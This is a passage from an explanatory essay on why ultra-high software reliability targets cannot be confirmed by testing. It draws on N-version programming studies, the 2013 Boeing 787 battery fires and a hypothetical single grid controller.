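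The second shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. Nancy Leveson and John Knight tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. In a more reliable system, shared errors could be too rare to see in a century of testing but still frequent enough to exceed the limit.

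Faster testing helps only if the system acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could reach the target in about 16 months. For a system that receives one input a second, like the grid controller, testing at the same speed would take 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli conclude that we must either relax such requirements to a level that tests can reach or give up trying to confirm them by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. He shows that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he doesn't expect this to be practical for every system. He also warns that developers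 who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

Errors that no test found can show up once an aircraft is in service. On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found one of its lithium-ion batteries on fire. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan.

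During certification, Boeing had calculated that a battery cell would vent (release its hot contents) about once in 10 million flight-hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when these two events occurred. That is a rate of at least one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times Boeing's estimate. If the estimate had been right, and the events independent, the probability of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 hours, a rate still more than 100 times the estimate.

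The error was in the model of the battery, so more precise arithmetic would not have corrected it. Boeing's analysis did not consider that a short circuit inside one cell could overheat that cell and then the other seven. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions it could meet in service, and the version it tested differed from the final design.

The FAA grounded the American 787s and, in April 2013, required airlines to install a modified battery, with a steel enclosure and a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, before flying them again. The number in the guidance stayed the same, but the advice on how to justify such numbers changed. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), the investigators blamed the incident partly on poor guidance about how manufacturers should justify key assumptions.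 They recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance on justifying such assumptions for new technology, and the FAA put that guidance into the 2024 circular. A manufacturer that can't validate a critical assumption should now make the analysis or the design more cautious, or show that the conclusion hardly depends on the assumption.

### A controller without a fleet

Boeing's mistake showed up quickly because many aircraft carried the same battery and the estimate was badly wrong. A single grid controller would take about six years to run for 52,000 hours. If its certified risk of one in a million per year were wrong by the same factor of 400, the true probability of a fatal blackout would be 1 in 2,500 per year. There would still be a 98% chance of forty years without a fatal blackout, and the regulator would have no reason to question the certificate.

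The 787 events also killed no one, so engineers could redesign the battery before a worse failure happened. A grid regulator could set limits on less serious events, such as overloaded lines, as aviation does for minor and major failures. The regulator could check those limits within a few years, but would learn only about dangers that show up first as overloads.

For new technology, the FAA suggests starting with cautious assumptions and relaxing them as experience accumulates, for example by extending the time between checks. This works for parts such as relays, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted. If the concern is a fatal blackout caused by the only controller of its kind, the regulator would retire the system before gathering enough experience to relax the assumptions.
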